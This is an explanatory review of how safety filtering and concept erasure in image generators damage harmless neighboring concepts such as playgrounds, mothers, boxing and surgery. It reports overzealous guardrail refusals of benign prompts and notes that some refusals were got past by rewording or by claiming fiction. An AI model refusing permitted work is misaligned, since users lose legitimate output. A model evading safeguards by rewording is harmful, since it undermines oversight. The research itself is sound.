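# Overgeneralized harm associations in safety-filtered image models

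## How image generators learn concepts and where safety filtering acts

When OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, the filter removed more pictures of women than of men. DALL·E 2 is a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from written prompts. Developers of these models commonly take steps like this to keep them from producing pornography or gore. The target concept of a safety measure is whatever its designers want to remove, such as nudity. Neighboring concepts are harmless things that resemble the target in meaning or looks, or that often appear in the same pictures. Women, mothers, playgrounds, boxing matches and operating theaters are neighbors of something a developer might want to remove. An overgeneralized harm association is a system's treatment of a harmless neighbor as unsafe because of its closeness to the target. Whether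 safety filtering produces such associations, or does some other kind of damage, depends on how the models work and which part of them a developer changes.

### From caption to picture

A text-to-image model needs a great many captioned pictures to learn from. DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released an open training set of 103.8 million, distilled from 2.9 billion.

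The model itself has two main parts, in the description that *SafeText* (2025) gives. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image generator then turns random noise into a picture, with those vectors as its guide. (Many models also contain an autoencoder, which compresses pictures so that the image generator has less to work on.)

The standard approach is to freeze a text encoder that has already been trained and train only the image generator, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose*, joining a frozen encoder called T5-Gemma to an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters. Removing pictures from the training set therefore changes what the image generator learns but leaves the frozen encoder's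 associations unchanged. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) instead presents a model that handles words and pixels in a single network, though it describes separate encoders as still the dominant arrangement.

Training the image generator is an exercise in removing noise. The training program takes a picture and spoils it by a known amount:

noisy picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, with the picture almost clean near 1 and almost gone near 0. The image generator receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the procedure this way. Over millions of examples, the predictions improve because the generator learns which shapes, colors and objects tend to go with which words, but this basic procedure does not label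 pictures as good or bad.

To draw a new picture, the model starts from noise alone. It predicts the noise, subtracts a small part of it, and repeats, often around 50 times, until a clean picture remains. At each step a mechanism called cross-attention relates the parts of the emerging picture to the vectors for the words in the prompt. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains that the result depends on both the words and their context.

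Most systems strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step the image generator predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

With s at 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, gives 20 as the top of the typical range. At high settings, the pictures follow the prompt more closely, but they can become more alike, and the mix of people in them can change. So anyone who compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one has to hold s fixed. Otherwise, a change in how the model draws "woman" may come from the guidance rather than the filter.

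### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector that represents a word, a prompt or a picture. Encoders learn to give similar meanings nearby embeddings, and nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "dog" is (3, 4) and "canine" is (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

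The numbers are invented, but the pair of words comes from *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022), which uses "dog" and "canine" to show that a language encoder places different words with the same meaning close together. The paper also compares the word "school" in two sentences that use it in different senses, and the two embeddings are less alike. Context therefore gives an encoder some way to tell a harmless use of a word from a harmful one.

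CLIP, one of the most common encoders, was trained on 400 million pictures and their descriptions, with one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own description and further from those of other descriptions, so the cosine similarity between a picture and a text measures how well they match. T5, the other common choice, was trained on text alone. With either model, two concepts can have similar embeddings because they mean similar things or because they often appear together in the training data, and the similarity score alone does not show which.

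### Where safety work acts

Developers can intervene in four places:

- In the training images, a dataset filter (a classifier or a rule) removes pictures that it judges unsafe before training starts.
- In the trained weights, concept erasure edits or fine-tunes the model so that it no longer draws the target concept.
- In the text encoder, further training changes the vectors that unsafe prompts produce, while the image generator stays as it was.
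- Around the model, guardrails check prompts or finished pictures and block those that they judge unsafe.

Some methods steer the model while it generates an image, without changing its weights. They have the same aim as concept erasure, and researchers often test them alongside it.

In practice, developers combine several of these. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtered training data, several rounds of fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts, and content filters on the company's own service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety classifiers on the training data and a series of guardrails. One checks requests before they reach the image model, another checks all text and image inputs, and a last one checks the finished picture. This layering makes causes hard to trace from outside, because users see only the result. If a commercial service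 will not draw a boxing match, the training data, the fine-tuning, the encoder or a guardrail could be responsible.

### Loss, shift and avoidance

Harmless concepts can suffer in more than one way, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running the different effects together.

Loss means the model draws a harmless concept worse than before, or cannot draw it at all. When Creţu and colleagues filtered pictures of children out of the training data, models trained on the remaining data were less likely to produce a playground from the prompt "playground".

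Shift means that the model still draws the concept, but differently. In the same experiments, the prompts "woman" and "mother" became less likely to produce pictures of young women. The pictures still showed women, so a test that checked only for a woman would have missed the change.

In avoidance, the only harm association in the strict sense, the system treats the harmless concept as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion steers pictures away from a written list of unsafe terms while the model runs, and the list includes "blood". If a user asked for a scene at a blood bank and the steering pushed the picture towards something else, that would be avoidance, because the system would be applying a rule meant for gore to a harmless medical scene.

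A dataset filter deletes pictures before the image generator is trained. The generator learns by predicting noise in the pictures that remain, so it gets no examples of the deleted concept and no signal that the concept is harmful. Creţu and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Nichol and colleagues trained a model without pictures of people and afterwards could not get it to draw people at all, in harmful scenes or benign ones. The model probably failed because it had hardly any material from which to learn what people look like, not because it had learned that people are dangerous.

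A model that has lost a concept and one that avoids it can produce similar images. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, observe that a model tends to produce a coherent picture even from a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". A model that steers away from a concept it could still draw also produces a coherent picture of something else. They therefore distinguish erasure that redirects the model's guidance, which may leave its knowledge of the concept in place, from erasure that destroys the knowledge. Their work concerns the concepts targeted for erasure, but the same caution applies to neighboring concepts. If a prompt for a playground yields an empty lawn, that is a sign of loss. Calling it avoidance requires further evidence that the model can still draw playgrounds and that something turns it away from them as it would from unsafe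 material.

The two conditions also call for different repairs. OpenAI said it filtered strictly because developers can always fine-tune a model later to teach it new things, whereas making it forget is much harder. By that reasoning, a model that never learned what a playground looks like can be repaired by training it on more pictures of playgrounds. More pictures may help little if a steering rule or a guardrail is still in force.

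### Counting a filter's mistakes

A false positive is a harmless image or prompt that a classifier marks as unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe.

If a filter screens 1,000 images, of which 20 are unsafe, and flags 50, including 18 of the unsafe ones, its recall is 18/20, or 90%. Its precision is only 18/50, or 36%, because the other 32 flagged images are false positives. Those 32 are only about 3% of the 980 harmless images. When unsafe images are rare, most of the images a filter removes can be harmless even if it misjudges very few of the harmless images. Unsafe images often are rare. Friedrich and colleagues used 7.94 million images, and their classifier judged 1.2% of them unsafe.

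Developers who care most about safety accept lower precision to get higher recall, as OpenAI did when it set its thresholds. Aubin and colleagues ran three detectors over their collection and dropped any image that at least one flagged, and they acknowledge that this may discard safe images. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, together they would remove almost 3% of harmless images.

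A classifier is most likely to misjudge harmless images that resemble the ones it is meant to detect, so its mistakes tend to concentrate in neighboring concepts. Losing 3% of the harmless images at random would hardly matter, because every concept would shrink only a little. Overall precision and recall do not show which concepts the mistakes affect.

### What FID and CLIPScore measure

Studies of the finished models often report an average quality score for a whole set of generated pictures. One of the most common is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture in two sets into a vector of features. FID then compares the mean and covariance of the features in one set with those in the other, and a lower value is better. The choice of sets varies between studies. Friedrich and colleagues compared 30,000 generated pictures with real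 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. *TRCE* (2025), which proposes an erasure method, instead compares pictures from the edited model with pictures from the original one, so a low FID in that study means that the editing changed little.

Since FID uses only means and covariances, it can rate two very different sets of pictures as similar. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of noise and adjusted them until their mean and covariance approached those of a large photo collection. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, closer to the collection than real photographs from it, which scored 58.6. This was a deliberate stress test, and no ordinary model would produce such images. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) points out a more everyday limitation, which is that FID describes a whole population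 of pictures and so can't be used to analyze errors prompt by prompt.

CLIPScore is calculated separately for each prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. *CLIPScore* (2021) explains that the multiplication only spreads the scores over more of the range from zero to one. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.30 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75.

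However, researchers usually report the average score over thousands of prompts, which can hide damage to a single concept. If 30 of 30,000 prompts mention a playground and their scores fall from 0.75 to 0.45, the overall average falls by only 0.0003. A shift in what the model depicts can leave even an individual prompt's score almost unchanged, because a picture of a 60-year-old woman fits the word "mother" about as well as one of a 30-year-old.

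## Four views of what safety filtering does to harmless concepts

Researchers have reached four conclusions about how safety filtering affects harmless concepts in image models. Some conclude that it damages concepts closely related to the ones it removes. Others find the damage negligible, or think better methods can avoid it. Some trace harmful associations to the web pictures and captions that models learned from before any safety work began. And some attribute refusals to guardrails separate from the model, in which case the refusals reveal little about what the model has learned. These conclusions come from individual papers rather than organized camps. The papers tested different models in different ways, and some support more than one conclusion.

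### Safety work damages neighboring concepts

A tiger looks like a cat. If a model draws both with many of the same internal features, an edit that disables those features to remove cats will also damage its images of tigers. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, call this "concept entanglement". They argue that it also affects artists with similar styles and things that people often name together, such as the sun and the moon.

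Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) add in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the damage is worse for concepts closer to the target. They also describe what they call attribute leakage. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The model could still draw birds, but it transferred the bench's material to the bird.

Dataset filters damage harmless concepts in a different way, because neighboring concepts share pictures as well as features. A photograph of a child on a swing also shows a playground, so a filter that removes pictures of children removes some pictures of playgrounds too. Creţu and colleagues make this argument about child filtering, and it holds even for a perfect child detector, which would still delete that photograph. When they trained more models using detectors that wrongly flagged fewer pictures, some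 side effects disappeared but new ones appeared.

They expect larger training sets to help with loss, because more pictures of playgrounds would pass the filter, but not to correct shift. In an invented example, a collection has 500 pictures of younger mothers and 500 of older ones. The filter removes 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, because younger mothers appear with children more often. That leaves 200 pictures of younger mothers and 400 of older ones, so the younger share falls from a half to a third. With ten times as many pictures, the share would still fall to a third.

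If this view is right, damage should be concentrated near the target, and average quality scores should mostly fail to reflect it. It should also be hard to protect neighboring concepts without restoring the target. Amara and colleagues report that when they gave an erasure method a list of related concepts to keep, those concepts improved only partly and the erased concept began to reappear. Evidence against the view would be that neighbors fared no worse than unrelated concepts, or that a method protected neighbors fully while keeping the target erased.

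Much of the evidence comes from animals, objects and artists. Saha and colleagues left people out of their benchmark, so applying their results to women or medical scenes requires a further inference. The papers describe harmless concepts being lost or shifting, but none shows that a model has come to treat tigers or playgrounds as dangerous.

### The cost is negligible or avoidable

Friedrich and colleagues use a controlled comparison to argue that filtering does negligible damage. They kept the model's design, training settings and random seed the same and changed only the training pictures. Removing the unsafe ones did not measurably worsen FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward, which estimates how much people would like a picture.

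Their explanation of how training data affects safety also suggests why filtering might do little damage to harmless concepts. They argue that a model fits the proportions of its training data, so once a dataset is large enough, the effect of filtering depends on the fraction of pictures removed rather than the number. Unsafe pictures were a little over 1% of their collection. Removing them should leave what the model learns about everything else mostly unchanged, unless they made up a large share of the pictures of some harmless concept.

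They also found that harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe pictures, whether or not the training data had been filtered. That is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't show that the pictures depicted what the user asked for well, since a blank lawn in response to "playground" would count as safe.

Designers of newer erasure methods argue instead that erasure damages neighboring concepts only because older methods remove the wrong thing. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) acknowledges that a target shares structure with its neighbors. Snoopy, for example, has features of his own and features common to cartoon characters. The paper's method, CARE, works on the vectors that cross-attention uses to guide what the image generator draws. An earlier method subtracts from each vector whatever points in the target's direction, including the shared part, whereas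 CARE changes the direction used for the subtraction.

A simplified example with two invented features shows the difference. Snoopy is (3, 4), where the first number represents what is unique to Snoopy and the second represents what cartoon characters share. Mickey Mouse is (0, 4). Subtracting the part of Mickey that points in Snoopy's direction leaves (−1.92, 1.44), so Mickey loses almost two-thirds of the shared structure. CARE first divides each of Snoopy's numbers by the average square of that feature across the protected concepts, plus a small constant. If Mickey is the only protected concept and the constant is 0.5, the new direction is (3/0.5, 4/16.5), or about (6, 0.24). Subtracting along that direction leaves Mickey almost unchanged at (−0.16, 3.99), while Snoopy becomes (−0.16, 3.87) and keeps little except the general look of a cartoon. Real vectors have far more entries, and the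 division becomes a matrix calculation.

Raising the constant brings CARE closer to the older method, while lowering it protects the neighbors more. The trade-off remains, but Upman and colleagues argue that CARE strikes a better balance. They report that it preserved most neighbors better when erasing cartoon characters and art styles. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, however, Mickey was harder to remove than with the older method.

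CARE also requires a list of concepts to protect. A developer who erases gore but doesn't think to list surgery may make the model worse at depicting surgery. Erasing cartoon characters is an easier test than erasing nudity or violence, which have vaguer boundaries and many more related concepts.

If this view is right, a filtered model should generate each neighboring concept as well as before, not just do as well on average. The child-filtering results are an obvious problem for this view. One possible reply is that children appear in many ordinary pictures, so filtering them out does far more harm than filtering out pornography. That reply would limit the claim to filtering targets that are rare in ordinary pictures.

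### The association was already in the web data

Safety work can't have created an association that existed before the work began. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) gave an early warning about such associations in *Multimodal datasets*, an audit of LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. The collection's makers used CLIP to select its contents, dropping any picture whose cosine similarity to its caption was below 0.3. Birhane and her colleagues argue that if CLIP wrongly links a group of people with something offensive, that mistake can affect which pairs are kept and carry over to models trained on them.

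Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, looked for such links in nine CLIP-type models. They compared how closely nonsexual photographs of scientists, doctors and executives matched descriptions of the profession and descriptions of sex. In most of the models, pictures of women in medicine and business matched the sexual descriptions more closely, relative to the professional ones, than pictures of men did. The researchers conclude that models learn this bias from web data and pass it on to image generators built with them. The models are old, but the results show that a harmful association can arise without concept erasure.

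Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, connected the data to the models more directly. For a word such as "sailor", they calculated what share of the pictures captioned with that word showed women rather than men. They then asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a sailor and calculated the same share. Across thousands of words, a straight-line fit from the share in the data predicted most of the variation in the share in the generated pictures. A similar test on CLIP gave a similar result.

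This is a correlation, and it concerns gender and social roles rather than harm. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the rest of the bias to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or to amplification by the models. Their caption counts are more relevant to harm. Crime-related words appeared disproportionately often with pictures of men and of people whom their classifier labeled Black or Middle Eastern. The data had too few examples for them to establish whether the racial pattern carries over into the models.

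Newer evidence suggests that a prompt's wording matters as much as gender in how sexualized a generated picture looks, so the link between women and sexual content may not be fixed. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated pictures of both men and women as more sexualized when the prompts were negatively worded, and pictures of women as less sexualized when the prompts were neutral.

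The natural test is to examine a model before any safety work. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a way to do this with CLIP alone, by adjusting images until CLIP matches them to a prompt and then counting how many a safety checker flags. But the study's checker, which comes with Stable Diffusion, is also based on CLIP, so it may share the bias it is supposed to detect.

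If the associations come from the web, unfiltered models should have them too, and their strength should follow the training data. Filtering out sexual pictures might weaken them. Finding an association in a filtered model but not in an otherwise identical unfiltered one would be strong evidence against this view. The view can explain why a harmless prompt yields a sexualized picture, but not why a model stops drawing playgrounds after someone filters out children.

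### Refusals come from separate guardrails

If one of OpenAI's guardrails blocked a request for an image of a boxing match, the harm association would be in that guardrail, and the image model itself might draw boxing well.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *OVERT* that some systems rely heavily on sensitive words and too little on context. Two of the systems they tested refused to illustrate a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, while two others accepted. They also found that DALL·E 3 behaved very differently through OpenAI's programming interface than through ChatGPT. That difference is hard to explain by what the image model has learned, if both use the same one.

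Other researchers have run into such refusals by accident. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, found that DALL·E 3 rejected most of its prompts about people, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepted nearly all of them. It attributes this to built-in safety filters, which is plausible, although the two models also differ in training data and design. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and calls such filters "overzealous". With some of the tools tested, refused requests went through on a second attempt or after the researchers explained that the content was fictional, which would not happen if the model had lost the concept.

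If guardrails are responsible, the same model should draw the concept normally once someone removes them, and rewording a request should often get it past the guardrails. If the model still refused after every external check was removed, that would count against this view.

Developers can also train refusal into the model itself instead of relying on a separate guardrail. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models that handle both text and images to refuse one chosen concept. The models refused it most of the time and never refused the concepts designated as safe. This shows that training a model to refuse does not necessarily make it refuse harmless things.

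The boundary between model and guardrail is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in the architecture of a general model. Such a model can answer a request for a picture with text. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no image for many prompts about race and religion, including neutral ones, and that its interactive version answered such prompts with text. Some of the prompts were abstract, such as one about the "social and cultural outlook" of Persian people. A filter may have blocked the requests, the model may have learned to be cautious, or it may have interpreted the prompts as questions.

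### Where the views agree and where they part

All four views could be true of a single service. If web captions link women with sexual content more often than they do men, a classifier that learned from similar data might flag harmless pictures of women more often. Deleting those pictures would change which women the image generator learns to draw, but might hardly affect average quality scores. If the service later refused to draw a breastfeeding mother, the cause could still be an unrelated guardrail.

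The disagreements that remain are narrower, and experiments can address most of them:

- **What was there before?** Those who blame web data expect harmful associations in models that nobody has filtered or edited. Those who blame safety work need to show a change from that starting point, which means testing the original model too.
- **What do filters remove?** Those who think the cost negligible need the deleted harmless pictures to be few and scattered. Those who see damage to neighbors expect some concepts to lose most of theirs.
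- **Do trained models change?** Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of average quality, while Creţu and colleagues found changes in particular concepts. These results can both be right. The open question is how often concept-level damage occurs when the target is something rarer than children.
- **Can edits be selective?** Amara and colleagues found that protecting neighbors lets the target return. Upman and colleagues think that a better choice of direction avoids much of that trade-off. The test that matters is whether this works for nudity and violence, including for neighbors that the developer did not think to list.
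- **What do refusals measure?** They may reflect a keyword rule, a separate classifier or the training of the model itself. Only someone who can run the same model with and without its guardrails can reliably tell these apart, and for most commercial services that means the developer.

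## Whether text encoders mix harmful and harmless meanings before any safety work

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, make it fairly easy to check which harmful associations a model had before any safety work. The creators of its training data had marked some pictures as potentially inappropriate, but Schramowski and colleagues note that the model's developers chose not to exclude them. The software included a checker that withholds unsafe pictures, but researchers could switch it off and see everything the model generated.

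### Harmless prompts that produced nudity

In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) tested whether generated pictures could replace real ones for training image classifiers. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the names of 100 ordinary categories and looked through the results with the safety checker off. The prompt "sarong", a kind of wraparound skirt, produced a few pictures with partial nudity. Adding a dictionary definition made this worse, which the researchers attributed to words in the definition such as "body". "Ski mask" also produced nudity when combined with certain backgrounds. They reported no such problem in the other 98 categories.

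Schramowski and colleagues combined the word "body" with the names of 50 countries, generated 100 pictures for each prompt and used a classifier to find exposed genitals. For Japan, more than 75% of the pictures were explicit, against an average of 35% for all the countries. The likely source was the training data. Among the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's embedding space, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with 22% for the average country. The researchers chose an ambiguous prompt to bring out the model's biases, so these rates do not apply to ordinary requests for pictures of Japanese people.

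The rates also depend on the set-up. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of prompt for the 50 largest economies and found nudity in 74% of 5,000 pictures, about twice the earlier average. Both teams used a detector called NudeNet but may have set it to count different things, so the gaps between countries within one study are more informative than any single rate.

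Those gaps persisted in at least one later Stable Diffusion model, SDXL-Turbo. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) reports that it produced explicit pictures about 75% of the time for "Asian body" and 65% for "Japanese body", but only 3% for "German body". This is weaker evidence about the effects of unfiltered data, because the developers may have filtered SDXL-Turbo's training pictures.

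### What CLIP associated with women

All these pictures came from complete models, so they do not show whether the association was in the text encoder or the image generator. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP by itself. Eight of their nine models were OpenAI's, and the ninth was an open version trained on LAION-400M.

The main tool was the embedding association test. Each photograph's score is its average cosine similarity to one set of descriptions minus its average similarity to another. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If photographs of women average 0.03, those of men average 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.025, then d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect.

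One experiment used standardized photographs of ten white women with neutral, angry, sad and happy expressions. The women wore a black shirt in some pictures and only a black bra above the waist in others. CLIP associated the pictures with shirts more strongly with descriptions of emotion. The difference was significant for anger in seven of the nine models tested, with effect sizes (d) up to 1.37, and for sadness in five, with effect sizes up to 1.61. A captioning program built on CLIP also used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women. Since the same women posed in both outfits, clothing is the most likely explanation.

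The comparison of professions was less tightly controlled. It found that pictures of women matched sexual descriptions more closely than pictures of men did. For each field, Wolfe and colleagues took 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from an image search and discarded any that were sexually suggestive. The bias was significant in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science, with effect sizes (d) of up to 1.20. The pictures of women and men may also have differed in pose, age or styling, which could have contributed to the result.

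Both experiments compared photographs with text. Stable Diffusion's image generator receives only the text vectors, so a bias in how CLIP represents photographs may not affect it. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* helps to separate bias in the text vectors from bias in the photograph vectors. It adjusted images until CLIP matched them to "a beautiful landscape", and Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged the result in three separate attempts.

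The researchers then searched a list of 11,913 words for those closest to the prompt. The nearest 20 were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". When they searched for the words closest to the finished image instead, they found slurs and obscenities. The text encoder had apparently linked the prompt to suitable words, and the harmful associations appeared only with the image. Those associations may even be a product of the method, since an image built to raise a single score can contain patterns that no ordinary photograph has.

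Celebrity names gave clearer evidence about the text encoder. For one actress, the checker flagged 94 of 100 images, and her name itself was close to many sexual words in the text space. An image generator using this encoder would start from a vector that already carried the association.

The strength of the effect varied with the training data. In three CLIP models of the same design, the checker flagged the following shares of images, averaged over five famous women and four famous men:

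| CLIP's training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |

Nine names are a small sample, but the women's average changed far more than the men's. That fits the view that the association comes from the web pictures and captions, which differed between the models.

The inversions also suggest that CLIP can be poor at using context. "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. If CLIP treats a prompt partly as an unordered collection of words, a harmless sentence around a suggestive word will do less to change how CLIP interprets that word. This could explain why a longer and more precise description of a sarong led to more nudity.

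### Is there a single "unsafe" region?

Most of these findings concern models from 2023 or earlier, and most concern sex. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured a wider range of unsafe meanings in the text encoder alone. They tested the assumption, used by several safety methods, that unsafe meanings share a few directions in the embedding space. If so, a developer can find those directions once and remove them from every prompt.

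The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 30 words or short phrases for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. The lists are broad, and the "unsafe" phrases include "autopsy", "depression" and "breasts", which all have many harmless uses. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, a version of CLIP, turned each phrase into a vector of 768 numbers.

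A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Park and colleagues found the subspace for a category using the singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the vectors' content they capture. The first k directions span a subspace of rank k.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The floor and a wall of a room meet along a line, so their first principal angle is 0°, and their second is 90°. The average of the squared cosines gives an overlap score, which is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, for the floor and wall and 1 for identical subspaces.

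On this measure, unsafe categories such as hate, self-harm and pornography looked almost as unrelated in this encoder as arbitrary harmless topics. Their average overlap was 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories. Groups of dog breeds, which are related, scored 0.076. Random subspaces of these sizes would score about 0.01.

Even the subspace for one category depended heavily on the choice of phrases. Two estimates from separate sets of five phrases had an overlap of 0.34, which rose to 0.56 with sets of ten. Subspaces for harmless categories were only slightly more stable. A subspace fitted to six unsafe categories captured much less of the seventh, and adding directions did not close the gap.

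Park and colleagues also calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. Let p be the share of the variation along each direction. The effective rank is:

exp(−Σ p log p)

The effective rank of four directions is 4 if they have equal shares, but about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The seven unsafe categories had effective ranks of around 22 each and 187 together. Removing most of the unsafe content would therefore require removing many directions.

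After centering, the effective rank can't exceed 29 for 30 phrases or 209 for 210 phrases. A varied list of harmless phrases might well come close to those limits too, but the study reports no such figure for comparison. The effective ranks of 22 per category and 187 overall also don't quite fit together. Seven categories at 22 could reach about 154 in total, plus at most 6 for differences between the categories' averages, which is well short of 187. The broad conclusion probably still holds, because the overlap scores also suggest that unsafe meanings are spread widely.

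### Harmless phrases near the boundary

If developers have to remove many directions, they may remove harmless meanings as well. Park and colleagues tested this with 150 phrases they call safety-adjacent, such as "boxing", "surgery" and "butcher shop". The phrases came from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife. The researchers compared them with general harmless phrases about subjects such as food, animals and household objects.

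They trained a linear classifier, which divides the embedding space with a single flat boundary, to separate unsafe phrases from the general harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe phrases that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless phrases but 27.0% of the safety-adjacent ones.

The phrase lists overlap slightly. "Bleeding" and "skinning" appear in both the unsafe and the safety-adjacent lists, which probably raises the 27% a little. "Doctor", "nurse", "athlete" and a few others appear in both harmless lists, which probably lowers it. Neither overlap is large enough to explain the gap.

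The gap is harder to interpret because the classifier's harmless training examples came from the general list, so little in its training taught it to classify "boxing" as safe. It might have learned a better boundary if those examples had included boxing and surgery. The result shows that a classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from random harmless ones will often misclassify harmless phrases that are close in meaning to unsafe ones. It does not show that the encoder lacks the information to distinguish them, and the classifier did label 73% of the safety-adjacent phrases correctly.

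### What happens when the unsafe directions are removed

Park and colleagues then removed a single unsafe subspace, built from all seven categories, from each phrase's vector and measured what was left. This operation, called projection, subtracts the part of the vector that lies inside the subspace and rescales the rest to the vector's original length.

As in the Snoopy example, projecting out the unsafe direction also removes whatever a neighboring concept shares with the target. A made-up example with three features shows how to measure the damage. Suppose the unsafe direction is the first feature, "boxing" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "landscape" is (0.1, 0, 0.995). Projection turns boxing into (0, 1, 0) and landscape into (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.8 for boxing and 0.995 for landscape. Boxing loses part of its legitimate meaning, that people are hitting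 each other.

The researchers measured how much each phrase changed using this cosine similarity and a count of how many of its ten nearest words stayed the same, with more weight on the closest. Unsafe phrases changed most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent phrases and then general harmless phrases. Removing more directions damaged the safety-adjacent phrases more and began to affect the general ones.

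The study's central trade-off is that a small subspace misses many unsafe meanings, while a large one distorts harmless ones. This trade-off supports the view that safety methods damage neighboring concepts, but only for methods that use one fixed set of directions for every prompt.

The researchers repeated the projection test with T5 and with a larger open version of CLIP from the image generator SDXL. They report the same general pattern in both, so the result does not depend on one encoder. But all three encoders are more than three years old. Some newer generators encode prompts with larger language models, where the pattern may be weaker or stronger.

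### Correcting one prompt at a time

Park and colleagues designed a method, CALM, to avoid the trade-off. It replaces the single list of unsafe phrases with pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases, such as "combat" and "competition", or "overdose" and "medicine".

CALM first checks whether a prompt needs correction. For each pair of unsafe and harmless phrases, it subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the harmless phrase from its similarity to the unsafe one. If a prompt about a boxing match scored 0.60 with "combat" and 0.66 with "competition", the margin would be −0.06, and that pair would count against correcting the prompt. CALM combines the margins within each category, giving more weight to the highest, and selects up to three categories with positive totals. If no category has a positive total, it makes no correction.

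For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe phrases and their counterparts to get a direction that points from harmless to unsafe. It then checks the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and moves any that lie too far in that direction. If a vector of length 1 reaches 0.30 along the direction, CALM moves it back to −0.05, just inside the safe side. It doesn't change vectors that are already there. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it makes a similar correction to the noise predictions.

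In a test on embeddings, a correction based on the differences between paired phrases preserved harmless meanings better than removing an unsafe subspace. Applying the correction only to the relevant categories preserved them better still.

The results for finished pictures are less complete. On one set of adversarial prompts, CALM cut the share that produced nudity from 80% to 8%. Average quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, with FID going from 24.53 to 24.68, but this average could hide damage to pictures of boxing or surgery. The researchers show example pictures for safety-adjacent prompts that look well preserved, but they do not measure how often pictures are preserved this well.

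CALM can also be expected to make some mistakes, because it still relies on closeness in the encoder to decide which prompts to correct. One of its pairs is "bleeding" and "redness". A prompt about a nurse treating a bleeding patient would probably be closer to "bleeding" than to "redness", and if enough other pairs in the category gave the same result, CALM would alter a harmless medical scene.

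### From nearby vectors to finished pictures

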